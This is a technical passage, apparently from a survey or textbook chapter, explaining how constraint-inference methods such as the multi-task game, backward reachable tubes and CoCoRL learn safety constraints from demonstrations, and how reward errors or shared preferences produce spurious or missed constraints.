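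In practice, the algorithm usually chose the bans. It found more than 90% of the real constraints on average and banned only about 2% of permitted tiles. In its main demonstration, on a 6-by-6 grid with ten recordings from each of two experts, it also learned that one expert liked grass and the other liked rocks, and gave water a negative weight for both. False bans were more common when there was only one recording, and they increased slightly as the grid grew from 5-by-5 to 10-by-10 with 20 recordings throughout.

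The simulated experts satisfied all the algorithm's assumptions. Their rewards were weighted sums of the four terrain features it used, and they chose paths with the probabilities its model assigned. Shah and colleagues found that using too few types made little difference, but they did not test features that omit something the demonstrators care about. They warn that the wrong number of types could merge different behaviours into one distorted reward, and suggest letting the algorithm choose the number. More types would not help with a missing feature that every type dislikes.

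They hope to apply the algorithm to cancer treatment, where patients share clinical limits but differ in how they weigh longer survival against severe side effects. If every patient in the data had declined an aggressive therapy because of its side effects, the algorithm could infer that clinical guidelines forbid it.

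## Using demonstrations from several tasks with known rewards

In Shah and colleagues' algorithm, one person crossing a rocky tile shows that the tile is allowed for everyone. Demonstrations of several tasks by one person can rule out false constraints in the same way. For example, a driver who avoids a lorry-filled road on the way to work may still use it to deliver a parcel, and that one trip shows that the road is allowed. The multi-task version of Kim and colleagues' game uses this evidence, but it still assumes that the learner knows the reward for every task.

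### One constraint and many rewards

Suppose K tasks take place in one environment, with the same dynamics and the same safety constraint but different rewards. For each task k, the learner receives a reward rₖ and demonstrations from a policy πEₖ. The game is then

max over c, min over all πₖ, max over all λₖ of Σₖ [ J(πEₖ, rₖ − λₖc) − J(πₖ, rₖ − λₖc) ].

The multi-task game sums the single-task game over the tasks, with one cost function c for all of them and a separate weight λₖ for each. Kim and colleagues point out that Lindner and colleagues' impossibility result does not apply here, because it concerns a single fixed penalty. The separate weights also correct for errors of scale. If one task's reward is twice as large as it should be, doubling that task's λₖ compensates and leaves c unchanged, at least when the demonstrator always picks the best option.

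The algorithm works as follows:

1. Keep only the candidate cost functions under which every task's demonstrator has a total cost of zero or less, and start with any of them.
2. For each task, train a policy to earn as much of that task's reward as possible while keeping its total cost at or below zero.
3. Pool the policies from all tasks and all rounds so far, and choose the remaining cost function that best separates them from the pooled demonstrations.
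4. Repeat, and keep the cost function that performs best on validation data.

The single-task game uses the demonstrator's own cost as the limit. A new task has no demonstrator to set a limit, so the multi-task version uses zero. If costs can't be negative, the first step requires c to be zero everywhere that any demonstrator went.

An accidental violation in any task's demonstrations also rules out the true constraint. If each task has a 2% chance of including such a violation, the chance that at least one does is 18% for ten tasks and 87% for a hundred.

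### An error in one reward, then in all three

Suppose three drivers use the four routes from the earlier examples. Route A is off limits, and route D is open but full of lorries. The supplied rewards don't account for lorries.

| Task | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commute | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| School run | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Delivery | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

A driver who dislikes lorries values D at 4 points less than its value in the table. Each driver takes the best permitted route. The method bans any route that scores higher than the demonstrated one, unless one of the drivers uses it.

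If only the commuter dislikes lorries, only the commute reward is wrong. The commuter takes B, the parent takes C and the courier takes D. If the method used only the commute, it would ban both A and D because they score higher than B. When it uses all three tasks, it correctly bans only A, because the courier's trips show that D is allowed.

If all three dislike lorries, all three rewards contain the same error. Route D is now worth −1 to the courier, who switches to B. The method then bans D along with A, because nobody uses D any more and it scores higher than the demonstrated route on both the commute and the delivery.

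The same thing happens with missed constraints. In the last two rows of the next table, nobody minds lorries, but the designer has wrongly subtracted 4 points from A.

| Reward error | Routes taken on the commute, school run and delivery | Inferred bans |
|---|---|---|
| D overrated on the commute only | B, C, D | A, correctly |
| D overrated on all three tasks | B, C, B | A and D, one of them spurious |
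| A underrated on the commute only | D, C, D | A, correctly |
| A underrated on all three tasks | D, C, D | None, missing the ban on A |

A shared reward error on D leads to a false constraint only if no task gives its driver a strong enough reason to use D. If the delivery on D paid just over 2 points more, the courier would put up with the lorries and use the route, showing that it isn't forbidden, even though all three rewards would still be wrong. A few tasks that give people a strong reason to do what they normally avoid are therefore more useful than many similar tasks.

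Learned penalties follow the same pattern. To reproduce every demonstrator's behaviour, the penalties must satisfy

λₖc = p* + eₖ for every task k,

where p* is the true penalty and eₖ is the reward error on task k. If all the errors equal e, then c = p* + e with every weight at 1 fits perfectly, and nothing in the fit reveals the error. If only the commute reward is wrong, that task requires a penalty on D and the other two require none, which no single c can provide. Some misfit remains, and a designer could use it to find the faulty reward.

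The program in Kim and colleagues' appendix gives demonstrator visits less weight than the veto does. It trains a neural network towards 1 on states that the learners visit and towards −1 on states that the demonstrators visit, and keeps the output between 0 and 1. If a state has n learner visits and m demonstrator visits, the best-fitting output is (n − m)/(n + m), or zero if that is negative. Kim and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.5 to draw their maze, which means the network marks a state as forbidden if learners visit it more than three times as often as demonstrators do.

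In the first row of the table, once the learners avoid A, the commute and delivery learners both use D, and so does the courier. If everyone makes the same number of trips, the output for D is 1/3, which is below the cut-off. But with three commute tasks that had the same faulty reward, the output would be 0.6, and the network would mark D as forbidden even though the courier uses it.

### Why errors tend to be shared

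Designers often write the rewards for related tasks from a template. In Kim and colleagues' maze experiment, all ten rewards have the form exp(−distance to the goal), and only the goal changes. If the demonstrations had come from real people who disliked sharp turns, every reward would have omitted that preference.

An earlier paper shows what more tasks can and can't do about such an error. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) assume that a person maximises θ* + R on each task. R is the known reward for the task, and θ* is an unknown part that stays the same across tasks. They define θ* to include both safety concerns and general preferences, so they do not try to separate a rule from a dislike. If every supplied reward is too high by e, the learner has to explain the person's behaviour with a θ that satisfies

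θ + R + e = θ* + R, so θ = θ* − e.

Written as a penalty, this is p* + e again.

Amin and colleagues prove that a learner that can choose the tasks can identify θ* quickly. In their construction, the person in each state can either stay there or move to a reference state worth zero, and stays only if θ* + R is at least zero in that state. By adjusting R and observing the choice, the learner halves the range of possible θ* values with each task, for every state at once. If θ* lies between −1 and 1, seven tasks are enough to find it to within 0.01. If every supplied reward is 0.3 too high, the learner instead finds θ* − 0.3, just as precisely, from the same seven tasks. Kim and colleagues' method doesn't require choosing the tasks or questioning the demonstrator, but with either method, extra tasks can't remove an error that all the supplied rewards share.

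As with learned penalties, this does no harm as long as the supplied rewards keep the same error. But if a designer adds the dislike of lorries to the next task's reward, the agent counts it twice.

### When demonstrations determine the constraint

Kim and colleagues also ask how many demonstrators it would take to determine the constraint completely. They describe each policy by how often it uses each state-action pair. A policy's total cost is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the cost of its pair, so the safe policies lie on one side of a flat boundary where the total cost equals the limit. It takes n independent points to determine such a boundary in n dimensions, for example two points for a line in a plane.

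This is why their Lemma 3.2, as mentioned earlier, asks for as many distinct optimal demonstrators as there are state-action pairs. No demonstrator's frequencies may be a mixture of the others', and every demonstrator must be pressed against the constraint, which means that some other policy would earn more reward. The true cost c* is then, up to scale, the only direction at right angles to all the differences between the demonstrators. (Taken literally, this is slightly too strong. Each policy's frequencies add up to one, so a cost that is the same everywhere is also at right angles to all the differences.)

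Real data rarely come close to meeting these conditions. A 10-by-10 grid with four directions of movement has 400 state-action pairs, so the lemma would need 400 suitable demonstrators, and a robot with continuous positions and speeds has infinitely many pairs. The lemma also requires every policy to lie in the interior of the set of possible policies, so each must use every available action at least occasionally. The lemma therefore suits caps better than bans, since a driver who obeys a strict ban never uses the banned action.

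The supplied reward determines which demonstrators are treated as limited by the constraint. Suppose a rule counts each delivery trip through a residential street as 1 unit and each trip past a hospital as 2, with a weekly cap of 6 units. One driver makes only six street trips, and another makes only three hospital trips. Both would like to make more trips, so their trip counts correctly determine the boundary.

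Now suppose the second driver makes only one hospital trip a week because there is no demand for more. Under the correct reward, the cap isn't what limits this driver, so the demonstration doesn't show where the cap lies. If the supplied reward overrates hospital trips, the learner assumes that the driver stopped at one because of the cap. It then infers a cost of 6 per hospital trip instead of 2, which would wrongly forbid a week with two trips of each kind.

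The opposite error makes the learner discard good evidence. If the supplied reward wrongly gives no value to street trips beyond the sixth, the first driver appears satisfied, so the learner leaves that driver out even though the cap did stop them. With only the other driver's point, the learner can't tell how the costs of the two kinds of trip compare.

### Doing well on new tasks without finding the exact constraint

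Because these conditions are demanding, Kim and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't require exact recovery. It assumes that tasks come at random from a fixed distribution. With enough training tasks, policies trained under one of the learned cost functions will be nearly as safe as the demonstrators and earn nearly as much reward, on average over new tasks.

For 1,000 candidate cost functions, 95% confidence and an average error of 0.1 per step, the bound behind their Lemma 3.3 requires about 2,100 tasks. Worst-case bounds like this usually require far more data than a method needs in practice.

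As in the single-task theorem, the safety guarantee holds even if the rewards are wrong, provided that costs can't be negative and the candidates include the true cost. The reward guarantee applies to the supplied rewards. Both guarantees cover only new tasks from the training distribution, including any errors in its rewards. If a designer later corrects the rewards, the task distribution changes and the theorem no longer applies.

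### Experiments with one task and with ten

In Kim and colleagues' single-task tests, which allowed only linear costs, the robot's speed limit was 0.75 and its position limit was a line with a slope of 0.5. The method received 20 demonstrations for each limit. The table shows average results over three seeds for the method after ten rounds and for a baseline based on Chou and colleagues' 2018 method.

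| Hidden rule | Method | Error in the slope or speed limit | Reward compared with demonstrator | True cost compared with demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Kim and colleagues | 0.000 | 72 higher | 134 lower |
| Position | Baseline | 0.311 | 385 lower | 1,958 higher |
| Speed | Kim and colleagues | 0.006 | 47 higher | 22 higher |
| Speed | Baseline | 0.246 | 28 higher | 135 higher |

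The baseline is very different from the original 2018 method. Sampling whole trajectories was impractical for runs of more than 1,000 steps, so Kim and colleagues searched for better policies instead and replaced the exact solver with a regression. The baseline also estimated the constraint only once. After a single round, their own method had a speed-limit error of 0.249, about the same as the baseline's, so the comparison mostly shows the value of repeated rounds.

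The multi-task test modeled the cost with a neural network instead of a linear function. A four-legged robot had to cross a maze from one of two starting positions on the left to one of ten goals on the right. It could walk through the walls, but each step inside a wall had a cost of 1. After one round, the learned policies matched the demonstrators' reward and safety on all ten tasks, and over further rounds the method recovered approximately the whole maze.

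Kim and colleagues printed the learned mazes as 10-by-10 grids of ones and zeros, so readers can count the mistakes. The true maze has 36 wall cells and 64 open ones. All four versions found every real wall cell.

| Constraint | Open cells wrongly marked as walls |
|---|---|
| Learned from one task | 15 |
| Average of ten constraints, each learned from one task | 16 |
| Maximum of the same ten constraints | 33 |
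| Learned from all ten tasks together | 0 |

The constraint learned from one task marked seven of the ten goal cells as walls. Averaging the ten separate constraints did no better, although together they had used the demonstrations from all ten tasks, so joint training mattered as well as the variety of tasks. If only one or two demonstrators cross an open cell, most of the separate networks will mark it as a wall, and so will their average. A network trained on the pooled demonstrations can learn from those few crossings that the cell is open.

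None of these tests included a deliberate reward error. The single-task demonstrators pursued the supplied reward. In the maze, a route planner headed for the goal that the reward specified, directing controllers trained to move in one direction at a time. The results show that using several tasks can remove spurious constraints caused by limited data. The three-driver example suggests that it would also remove those caused by an error in a single reward, but the experiments didn't test this.

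The later paper *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* uses a method based on the multi-task game to train a safety filter, which changes a controller's commands as little as possible to keep a robot safe. In place of a reward, the method takes a reference controller that ignores safety, such as one that drives straight to the goal. The paper warns that the method can learn that permitted states are forbidden if the expert departs from the reference controller where following it would be safe. For example, if the expert prefers a gentle curve, the method could infer that the straight path is dangerous.

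In its experiments, the expert used the reference controller itself, so there was no such mismatch. In the simplest experiment, a robot had to pass a round obstacle, and the method received 150 demonstrations with different starts and goals. The method still marked open ground far from the obstacle as forbidden, because the demonstrations were concentrated near the obstacle. With the resulting filter, the robot never hit the obstacle and reached its goal in 80.6% of runs, compared with 86.2% for a filter trained on correct safety labels.

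### States from which failure is unavoidable

Even with correct rewards and plenty of tasks, the method may mark more states than the original rule forbids. Qadri and colleagues found that it can also mark the states from which breaking the rule is unavoidable. Control engineers call these states, together with the states where failure has already happened, the *backward reachable tube* of the failure.

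For a vehicle approaching a wall, failure means hitting it. A vehicle travelling at v m/s that can brake at a m/s² needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. At 20 m/s, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres, and a loaded truck that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50. If both are 30 metres from the wall at that speed, the car is safe, but the truck is inside the tube because it can't stop in time.

Qadri and colleagues prove that an expert told to avoid the wall has the same best policies as an expert told to avoid the whole tube. The tube includes the wall, and any policy that enters the tube eventually hits the wall, so a policy that avoids either one must avoid both. The proof holds for any measure of performance, so correcting the reward can't help the learner distinguish the two rules.

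More tasks with the same vehicle can't help inside the tube either, because no safe demonstrator enters it on any task. They do help outside the tube, because several demonstrators can cover those states between them. But if all the demonstrators avoid a permitted state, perhaps because they share a dislike that the rewards omit, the ideal classifier marks that state as forbidden too.

In the round-obstacle simulation described earlier, Qadri and colleagues used about 200 start-goal pairs. The agile car could adjust its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 in either direction, and the sluggish one by up to 0.7. They computed the true tubes directly from the car's equations of motion. They attribute the errors in the learned constraints to states that the demonstrations covered poorly.

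This result limits transfer between vehicles because a learned tube depends on the dynamics. In their survey, Liu and colleagues treat a constraint as independent of the dynamics in the example they use to recommend constraints over penalties. With the truck's constraint, the car would have to stay twice as far from the wall as it needs to.

Transferring a constraint in the other direction, from a more agile vehicle to a sluggish one, does no harm if the sluggish vehicle can do only a subset of what the other can. Any state that dooms the more agile vehicle also dooms the sluggish one, so avoiding the learned tube rules out only states that the sluggish vehicle had to avoid anyway. The truck, for example, would still need exactly 50 metres. Qadri and colleagues say that a constraint learned on a moderately agile vehicle would make a sluggish one too cautious, but that doesn't follow in this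 case.

A tube can also be mistaken for a reward error. If a learned constraint extends half a metre beyond an obstacle, the vehicle may be unable to stop in time within that margin, or the demonstrator may like some extra room. Where the obstacle and the dynamics are known, a designer can compute the tube, as Qadri and colleagues did, and compare it with the learned constraint. Any part of the constraint outside the tube needs another explanation, such as a preference missing from the reward or a gap in the demonstrations.

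## Inferring constraints with no reward at all

The multi-task game still needs a reward for every task, but Lindner and colleagues' method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), does not need to know the demonstrators' rewards. It needs several demonstrators who obeyed the same constraints while pursuing different goals. It permits the range of behaviour that the demonstrators cover between them and forbids everything else. Reward errors therefore cannot affect the result, but a preference shared by all the demonstrators still can, because it keeps them away from behaviour that the constraints allow.

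### From behaviour to cost limits

CoCoRL describes each policy by its feature expectations, the discounted totals of chosen measurements that the policy produces on average:

f(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ) ]

With two measurements, such as time spent speeding and time spent too close to other cars, every policy is a point on a plane. With d measurements, it is a point in d dimensions. The method assumes that each real constraint caps a weighted sum of these numbers,

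φ · f(π) ≤ ξ,

where the weights φ and the cap ξ are unknown. It then works as follows:

1. Compute the feature expectations of each safe demonstrator, or estimate them by averaging several recordings.
2. Take the convex hull of these points, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. On a plane, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins.
3. Write each flat face of the hull as an inequality. Each inequality gives a cost function and a cap, so together they define an ordinary constrained Markov decision process.
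4. For a new task, use a standard constrained reinforcement learning algorithm to find the policy inside the hull that earns the most reward.

Only the last step uses a reward, the one for the new task. If a designer gets this reward wrong, the agent will pursue the wrong goal, but the inferred constraints stay the same.

The number of inferred limits can differ from the number of real ones. A hull around many demonstrations can have many faces, so Lindner and colleagues' program adds points one at a time, always choosing the one furthest from the current hull, and stops when the remaining points are close to it. This makes the hull slightly smaller than it could be, which sacrifices some flexibility but no safety.

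### Why a mixture of safe policies is safe

Suppose a rule caps a driver's use of residential streets at an average of 6 trips a week. One driver averages 4 trips and another averages 6. Someone who tosses a coin every Monday and copies one of them for the week will average 5, which is also within the cap. In general, if a policy's feature expectations are a mixture of those of π₁ and π₂, with a share λ from π₁, its cost is

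φ · f(π) = λ φ · f(π₁) + (1 − λ) φ · f(π₂) ≤ λξ + (1 − λ)ξ = ξ.

The same holds for any number of demonstrators and caps. Every point in the hull is a mixture of demonstrated points, so any policy whose feature expectations fall inside the hull is safe, even if nobody demonstrated it. This is Lindner and colleagues' Theorem 1.

The proof relies on the demonstrators being safe, not on their goals or skill. A driver who takes an unusual route for an unusual reason contributes a safe point just as an expert does. The same argument covers strict bans, because a mixture of two policies that never enter a forbidden place never enters it either.

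This prevents one of the two failures that a reward error can cause. In the four-route example, the real ban on route A went undetected because the supplied reward underrated that route. If CoCoRL used the share of trips on each route as its features, it would keep every agent off A because no demonstrator used it. This would hold however much a new task rewarded taking A.

### Two features and a shared dislike

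Suppose a city limits each driver's total use of two quiet streets, School Lane and Hospital Road. Let f₁ and f₂ be a driver's average use of each, measured so that the true limit is

f₁ + f₂ ≤ 1,

with neither feature below zero. The safe policies form a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). If one demonstrator avoids both streets, another uses only School Lane up to the limit, and a third does the same with Hospital Road, their three points are exactly these corners. The hull is the whole triangle, and its sloping side gives the true limit.

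If every driver dislikes Hospital Road because of its lorries, nobody uses it, and every demonstration has f₂ = 0. The hull then shrinks to the line between (0, 0) and (1, 0), and the inferred limits include f₂ ≤ 0, which bars all use of Hospital Road. More drivers with the same dislike would only add points to the same line.

The table shows how this hurts performance on a new task that gives a reward of 1 for each unit of School Lane and 3 for each unit of Hospital Road.

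| Demonstrators | Share of the true safe set recovered | Best reward allowed on the new task |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) | All | 3 |
| (0, 0), (1, 0) | None of its area, only a line | 1 |
| (0, 0), (1, 0), (0.8, 0.2) | One fifth | 1.4 |

In the last row, one driver uses Hospital Road a little. This shows that the street isn't banned, but the agent can't use it more than that driver does.

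The spurious constraint in the second row comes from the same dislike that misled methods with a supplied reward, but the mechanism differs. Those methods banned a route because the reward made it look too good to ignore. CoCoRL bars Hospital Road because no demonstration covers it, regardless of how attractive the street looks. Shah and colleagues' algorithm made a similar error when it banned unvisited tiles.

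A known reward can therefore help if it is correct. When a driver doesn't take a street because they don't need it, that is no evidence that the street is closed, and a method with the correct reward can treat it as open. CoCoRL can't distinguish a street the driver doesn't need from one that is closed, so it forbids the street.

### In what sense the safe set is the largest possible

Lindner and colleagues prove that enlarging the hull even slightly, to allow for gaps in the demonstrations, is not guaranteed to be safe. For any policy outside the hull, there are rewards and constraints that would make every demonstrator's behaviour optimal while forbidding that policy. For example, the real constraints could be the faces of the hull, and the demonstrators could be indifferent between all policies. Everything outside the hull would then be forbidden, but the demonstrations couldn't rule this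 case out, because all of them would be permitted and optimal.

The hull is therefore the largest set a designer can defend using only the demonstrations and the assumption that they are safe. It isn't the most likely safe set, since most people would guess that a street nobody happens to use is still open. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes the inferred constraint as pessimistic, or worst-case, in contrast to the smallest constraint that would explain the demonstrations.

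A policy outside the hull may still be safe. In an appendix, Lindner and colleagues describe a second set of policies that must be unsafe. They assume that every demonstrator is optimal for some linear reward, and that each of these rewards gives different returns to at least two demonstrated policies. A policy must then break a constraint if it would beat a demonstrator under every reward that could explain that demonstrator's choice. Policies in neither set remain unclassified.

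In the two-street example, this second set contains nothing that a driver could actually do. Starting from the demonstrator at (1, 0), the policies that must be unsafe have the form

(1, 0) + a(1, 0) + b(1, −1) = (1 + a + b, −b),

with a and b above zero, so they all require a negative amount of driving on Hospital Road. The other two corners give equally impossible policies. Full use of both streets, the point (1, 1), is therefore undecided, even though the hull matches the true safe set exactly. The driver at (1, 0) might simply like School Lane and dislike Hospital Road, while the driver at (0, 1) has the opposite tastes. Their behaviour would then be the same if the city had a separate limit of 1 on each street and allowed (1, 1).

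A supplied reward could settle the question. Suppose the designer supplies a reward of 2 for each unit of School Lane and 1 for each unit of Hospital Road. The driver at (1, 0) earns 2 but would have earned 3 at (1, 1), so something must have forbidden that point. This conclusion doesn't follow if the driver actually dislikes Hospital Road. CoCoRL doesn't use this kind of evidence, so it doesn't depend on the reward being right. Lindner and colleagues suggest using the undecided policies as a starting point for requesting new demonstrations.

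### How many demonstrations it takes

Safety holds from the first demonstration, but a hull around one demonstrator is a single point, so an agent would have to match that demonstrator's feature expectations exactly. Lindner and colleagues measure the reward lost to this caution as regret, the most reward any safe policy could earn on a new task minus the most a policy in the hull could earn. In the two-street example, regret on the new task is 2 when nobody uses Hospital Road.

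They prove that average regret approaches zero as demonstrations accumulate, provided that every demonstrator is exactly optimal within the constraints, every reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the new task's reward is drawn from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards. When rewards and constraints are linear, the best safe policy is at a corner of the true safe set, as in the triangle. Each optimal demonstrator therefore reveals a corner, barring exact ties, and the agent has no regret once a demonstration has revealed the corner that is best for the new task.

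If the true safe set has N corners, the probability of any regret is at most δ after

k ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − δ/N)

demonstrations. For the triangle and a probability of 5%, this comes to 244. The bound is cautious because it allows for corners that demonstrators rarely choose. If all three corners were equally popular, eight demonstrations would be enough.

The shared dislike of Hospital Road is consistent with this theorem. If every demonstrator dislikes the street, the third assumption implies new users dislike it too, so they lose nothing if it is barred. A delivery company that values Hospital Road doesn't meet this assumption. The theorem therefore covers new tasks only if they share whatever preferences the demonstrators had in common.

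A second result replaces perfect demonstrators with noisy ones, who follow the exponential choice model described earlier. The required number becomes

k ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − exp(−βd/(1 − γ))),

where β describes how reliably they choose well. With two features, β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the triangle would need about two billion demonstrations. The proof also treats the chance of choosing a corner exactly as positive, which makes sense only if demonstrators pick from a finite list of policies. If they can vary their behaviour continuously, their points may come very close to a corner without reaching it, so one would expect the regret to shrink without ever being exactly zero. The result is useful as evidence that imperfect demonstrators don't block progress, but not as a guide to how much data to collect.

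Estimating the feature expectations adds another error, because a few recordings may make a driver look safer or less safe than that driver is on average. Lindner and colleagues bound the number of recordings per demonstrator that keeps any excess cost below ε with high probability:

n > d ln(mk/δ) / (2ε²(1 − γ)),

where m is the number of real constraints. For 200 demonstrators, four features, four constraints, an excess of 0.1, a 5% chance of failure and a discount factor of 0.9, this gives about 19,000 recordings each. The printed proof leaves out a square when it applies a standard inequality, and Hoeffding's inequality, which suits costs between 0 and 1 per step, gives about 48,000.

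A demonstrator may supply only one recording, such as a single drive to work. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that guaranteeing safety from so little data needs a further assumption, such as that each individual recording is safe or that the environment has no randomness. Another option is to draw a region of uncertainty around each point and keep only what would be inside the hull wherever in those regions the true points lie. This guarantees safety with high probability, but if the regions are large, nothing may be left.

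### Tests on grids and at an intersection

Lindner and colleagues first tested CoCoRL on 10-by-10 grids with 20 goal cells and 10 limited cells. Four constraints, with random costs and caps, restricted how often an agent could visit the limited cells. The demonstrators' rewards averaged 1 on goal cells and 0 elsewhere, with small random differences. They averaged the results over 100 random seeds in each of three settings:

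- The new tasks came from the same distribution as the demonstrators' tasks.
- The new tasks had a different set of goals.
- The demonstrators moved in a random direction 20% of the time, but the new agent always moved as intended.

CoCoRL's policies were safe in all three settings, and as the number of demonstrations grew, their reward approached the highest that a safe policy could get. The third setting tests a change in the environment, though perhaps in the easier direction. An agent with full control can reproduce the demonstrators' pattern of visits by deliberately moving at random, but an agent that slips can't move as if it had full control.

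The second test used a driving simulator with a four-way intersection. Each driver wanted to turn left, turn right or go straight, and had personal preferences about speed and heading. The real constraints limited the average share of time spent speeding (20%), driving too close to another car (20%), off the road (10%) and in collisions (5%). Across five random seeds, CoCoRL's policies were safe throughout and earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations.

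They also tested two kinds of transfer at the intersection. In one, the demonstrators only turned left or right, and the new agent had to go straight. In the other, the constraints came from demonstrations in traffic with very defensive drivers, and the new agent had to cross among very aggressive ones. CoCoRL remained safe in both.

This record depends partly on a fallback controller. When the hull was small, the search algorithm sometimes found no policy inside it, and the program then used the fallback, which stopped the car before the intersection and kept it there, earning no reward. A stationary car keeps the average number of violations low, so the averages alone overstate how well the inferred constraints worked. Lindner and colleagues checked separately and found that every policy the search did find inside the hull satisfied the true constraints. The fallback also requires the designer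 to know a safe behaviour in advance. Stopping is an easy choice at a simulated intersection, but it may not be safe on a real motorway.

The CoCoRL paper compares its method with an idealised form of imitation, which stores every demonstrator's policy and picks the one with the highest reward on the new task. At the intersection, imitation got more reward than CoCoRL when the tasks and traffic stayed the same, because it didn't have to search for a policy. It performed much worse when the new task was to go straight, which no demonstrator had done, and it broke the constraints when the other drivers were aggressive.

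### True rewards without safety

The other baselines used inverse reinforcement learning, and one of them received every demonstrator's true reward. It learned a single penalty to add to all of those rewards, then added it to the new task's reward. On the grids, it earned high rewards but broke the constraints, even though its reward error was zero. Two baselines without the true rewards also produced unsafe policies. In further grid tests without transfer, both became safe with enough demonstrations but earned less reward than they could have, while the baseline with the true rewards remained unsafe.

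Lindner and colleagues explain these failures with two impossibility results. They prove them using a problem with one state and two actions, a₁ and a₂. The agent may take each action at most half of the time, so the only safe policy is to split its choices evenly.

Their Proposition 1 concerns inferring a reward and then optimising it without constraints. For the even split to be optimal, both actions must have the same reward. But in that case always taking a₁ is optimal as well, and it breaks a cap. The inferred reward therefore can't tell a safe policy from an unsafe one. (A solver with a bonus for randomness would happen to choose the even split here, so the proposition shows that unsafe policies can be optimal, not that every solver will pick one.)

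Their Proposition 2 concerns a penalty shared between tasks. Suppose a₁ and a₂ each earn 1 on one task, while on another a₁ earns 0 and a₂ earns 1. The demonstrators split their choices evenly on both tasks because the caps allow no other split.

| Task | Reward for a₁ / a₂ | Penalty that makes an even split optimal |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 / 1 | The same on both actions |
| Second | 0 / 1 | 1 higher on a₂ than on a₁ |

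No single penalty satisfies both rows, even though the rewards are correct and the demonstrators are perfect, because the method represents a cap as a fixed penalty. If the penalty is smaller than what the agent gains by breaking the cap, the agent breaks it every time, and if it is larger, the agent never uses the capped action, even within the allowed amount.

This matches the results at the intersection. The policies from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, which also lowered the reward, but they broke the speed and distance limits, which conflicted with the reward. Violations became substantially more frequent when the penalty was moved to a new reward, and Lindner and colleagues think this is probably because the penalty was no longer the right size.

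A correct reward is therefore not enough to make a method safe. But the comparison was only with fixed penalties and did not include methods that use a known reward to infer an explicit constraint, such as those of Scobee and Sastry or Anwar and colleagues. It therefore can't show whether CoCoRL would be safer than those methods when their reward is correct.

### Weights that differ between tasks

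Kim and colleagues answer Proposition 2 by noting that their multi-task game gives each task its own weight. This helps in the two-action problem. Suppose the cost is 0 for a₁ and 1 for a₂. With a weight of 0 on the first task and 1 on the second, both actions have equal value on each task, so the even split is optimal on both.

A third task shows the limit of this answer. Suppose a₁ earns 1 and a₂ earns 0. The penalty must now be higher on a₁, but the second task required a cost that was higher on a₂. Since the weights can't be negative, no single cost function works for all three tasks. This is because the problem has two caps, one for each action. Kim and colleagues' reply is correct under their theory's assumption of one true cost function, which doesn't hold here.

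CoCoRL handles the third task without difficulty. All the demonstrators split their choices evenly, so the hull is a single point, and the new agent must also split its choices evenly on every task.

### Replaying the past

Kim and colleagues object more generally that CoCoRL forces the learner to replay what earlier experts did, so it can't generalise meaningfully and may perform very badly on a new task. Liu and colleagues repeat the objection in their survey.

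The objection is almost literally true on the grids. The features recorded how often an agent took each action in each cell, so a policy could be in the hull only if it acted like a mixture of demonstrators. When the reward is a weighted sum of those features, its highest value in the hull is always at a corner, and each corner is one demonstrator's policy. CoCoRL therefore did no better than choosing the most suitable demonstrator and copying them. This is consistent with the results, where idealised imitation matched CoCoRL exactly in unchanged environments, even with new goals.

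The driving test is the best available answer to the objection. An agent that learned from drivers who only turned left or right went straight safely, which no mixture of those drivers would have done. It could do this because Lindner and colleagues built the hull from only four features: speeding, driving too close, colliding and leaving the road. The agent had to keep these within the demonstrated range but could otherwise choose its own route and speed.

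One of the simulator's nine features recorded whether the car had reached its goal by going straight. Every demonstrator in the transfer test had a value of zero for this feature, so including it in the hull would have made the inferred limits bar going straight, just as the two-street example barred Hospital Road. Lindner and colleagues note that their method also works with all nine features but needs more varied demonstrations to learn that the other five are harmless.

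How well CoCoRL generalises thus depends largely on which features the designer leaves out. By choosing the four safety features, the designer decides in advance that direction of travel is a matter of preference and speeding a matter of safety. Designers face a similar choice when they learn a reward and a constraint together. Choosing features requires less knowledge than specifying everybody's reward, since the designer doesn't need to know how much anyone values a left turn.

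Kim and colleagues similarly assume that the true cost is among their candidates. With that assumption and rewards for every task, their method can allow unvisited places if nothing indicates that they should be forbidden. The two groups tested their methods in different environments, so their experiments don't show which generalises better.

### What takes the place of the reward

CoCoRL needs safe demonstrations, and even one unsafe demonstration can widen the inferred limits. Suppose a careless driver in the two-street example uses each street at 0.8, for a total of 1.6. The hull then extends to that point. On the task that gives a reward of 1 for School Lane and 3 for Hospital Road, the best policy in the hull copies the careless driver and exceeds the true limit by 60%. Using a supplied reward wouldn't necessarily catch this, since methods that use one also treat demonstrated behaviour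 as permitted. But CoCoRL relies on every demonstrator at the edge of the hull, where behaviour is most extreme. Lindner and colleagues list the need for safe demonstrations among the method's main limitations, along with the need for features.

Having too few features can cause failures, as can having too many. For example, a road might have an obstacle in the middle, and the only feature might be a car's average position, from 0 at the left kerb to 1 at the right. One demonstrator passes the obstacle at 0.2 and another at 0.8. A car that drives straight down the middle hits the obstacle, but its average of 0.5 is inside the hull. The proof doesn't apply, because no cap on average position can express the rule against hitting things. Adding a feature that counts collisions solves the problem, since both demonstrators have a value of zero.

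With adequate features, the inferred limits can still hold when the vehicle or traffic changes. If a cap on collisions stays the same, any policy whose feature expectations are inside CoCoRL's hull still satisfies it, however the car moves. A sluggish vehicle may have no such policy, in which case it needs a fallback. The constraints that Qadri and colleagues studied transfer less well because they depend on how quickly the vehicle can stop.

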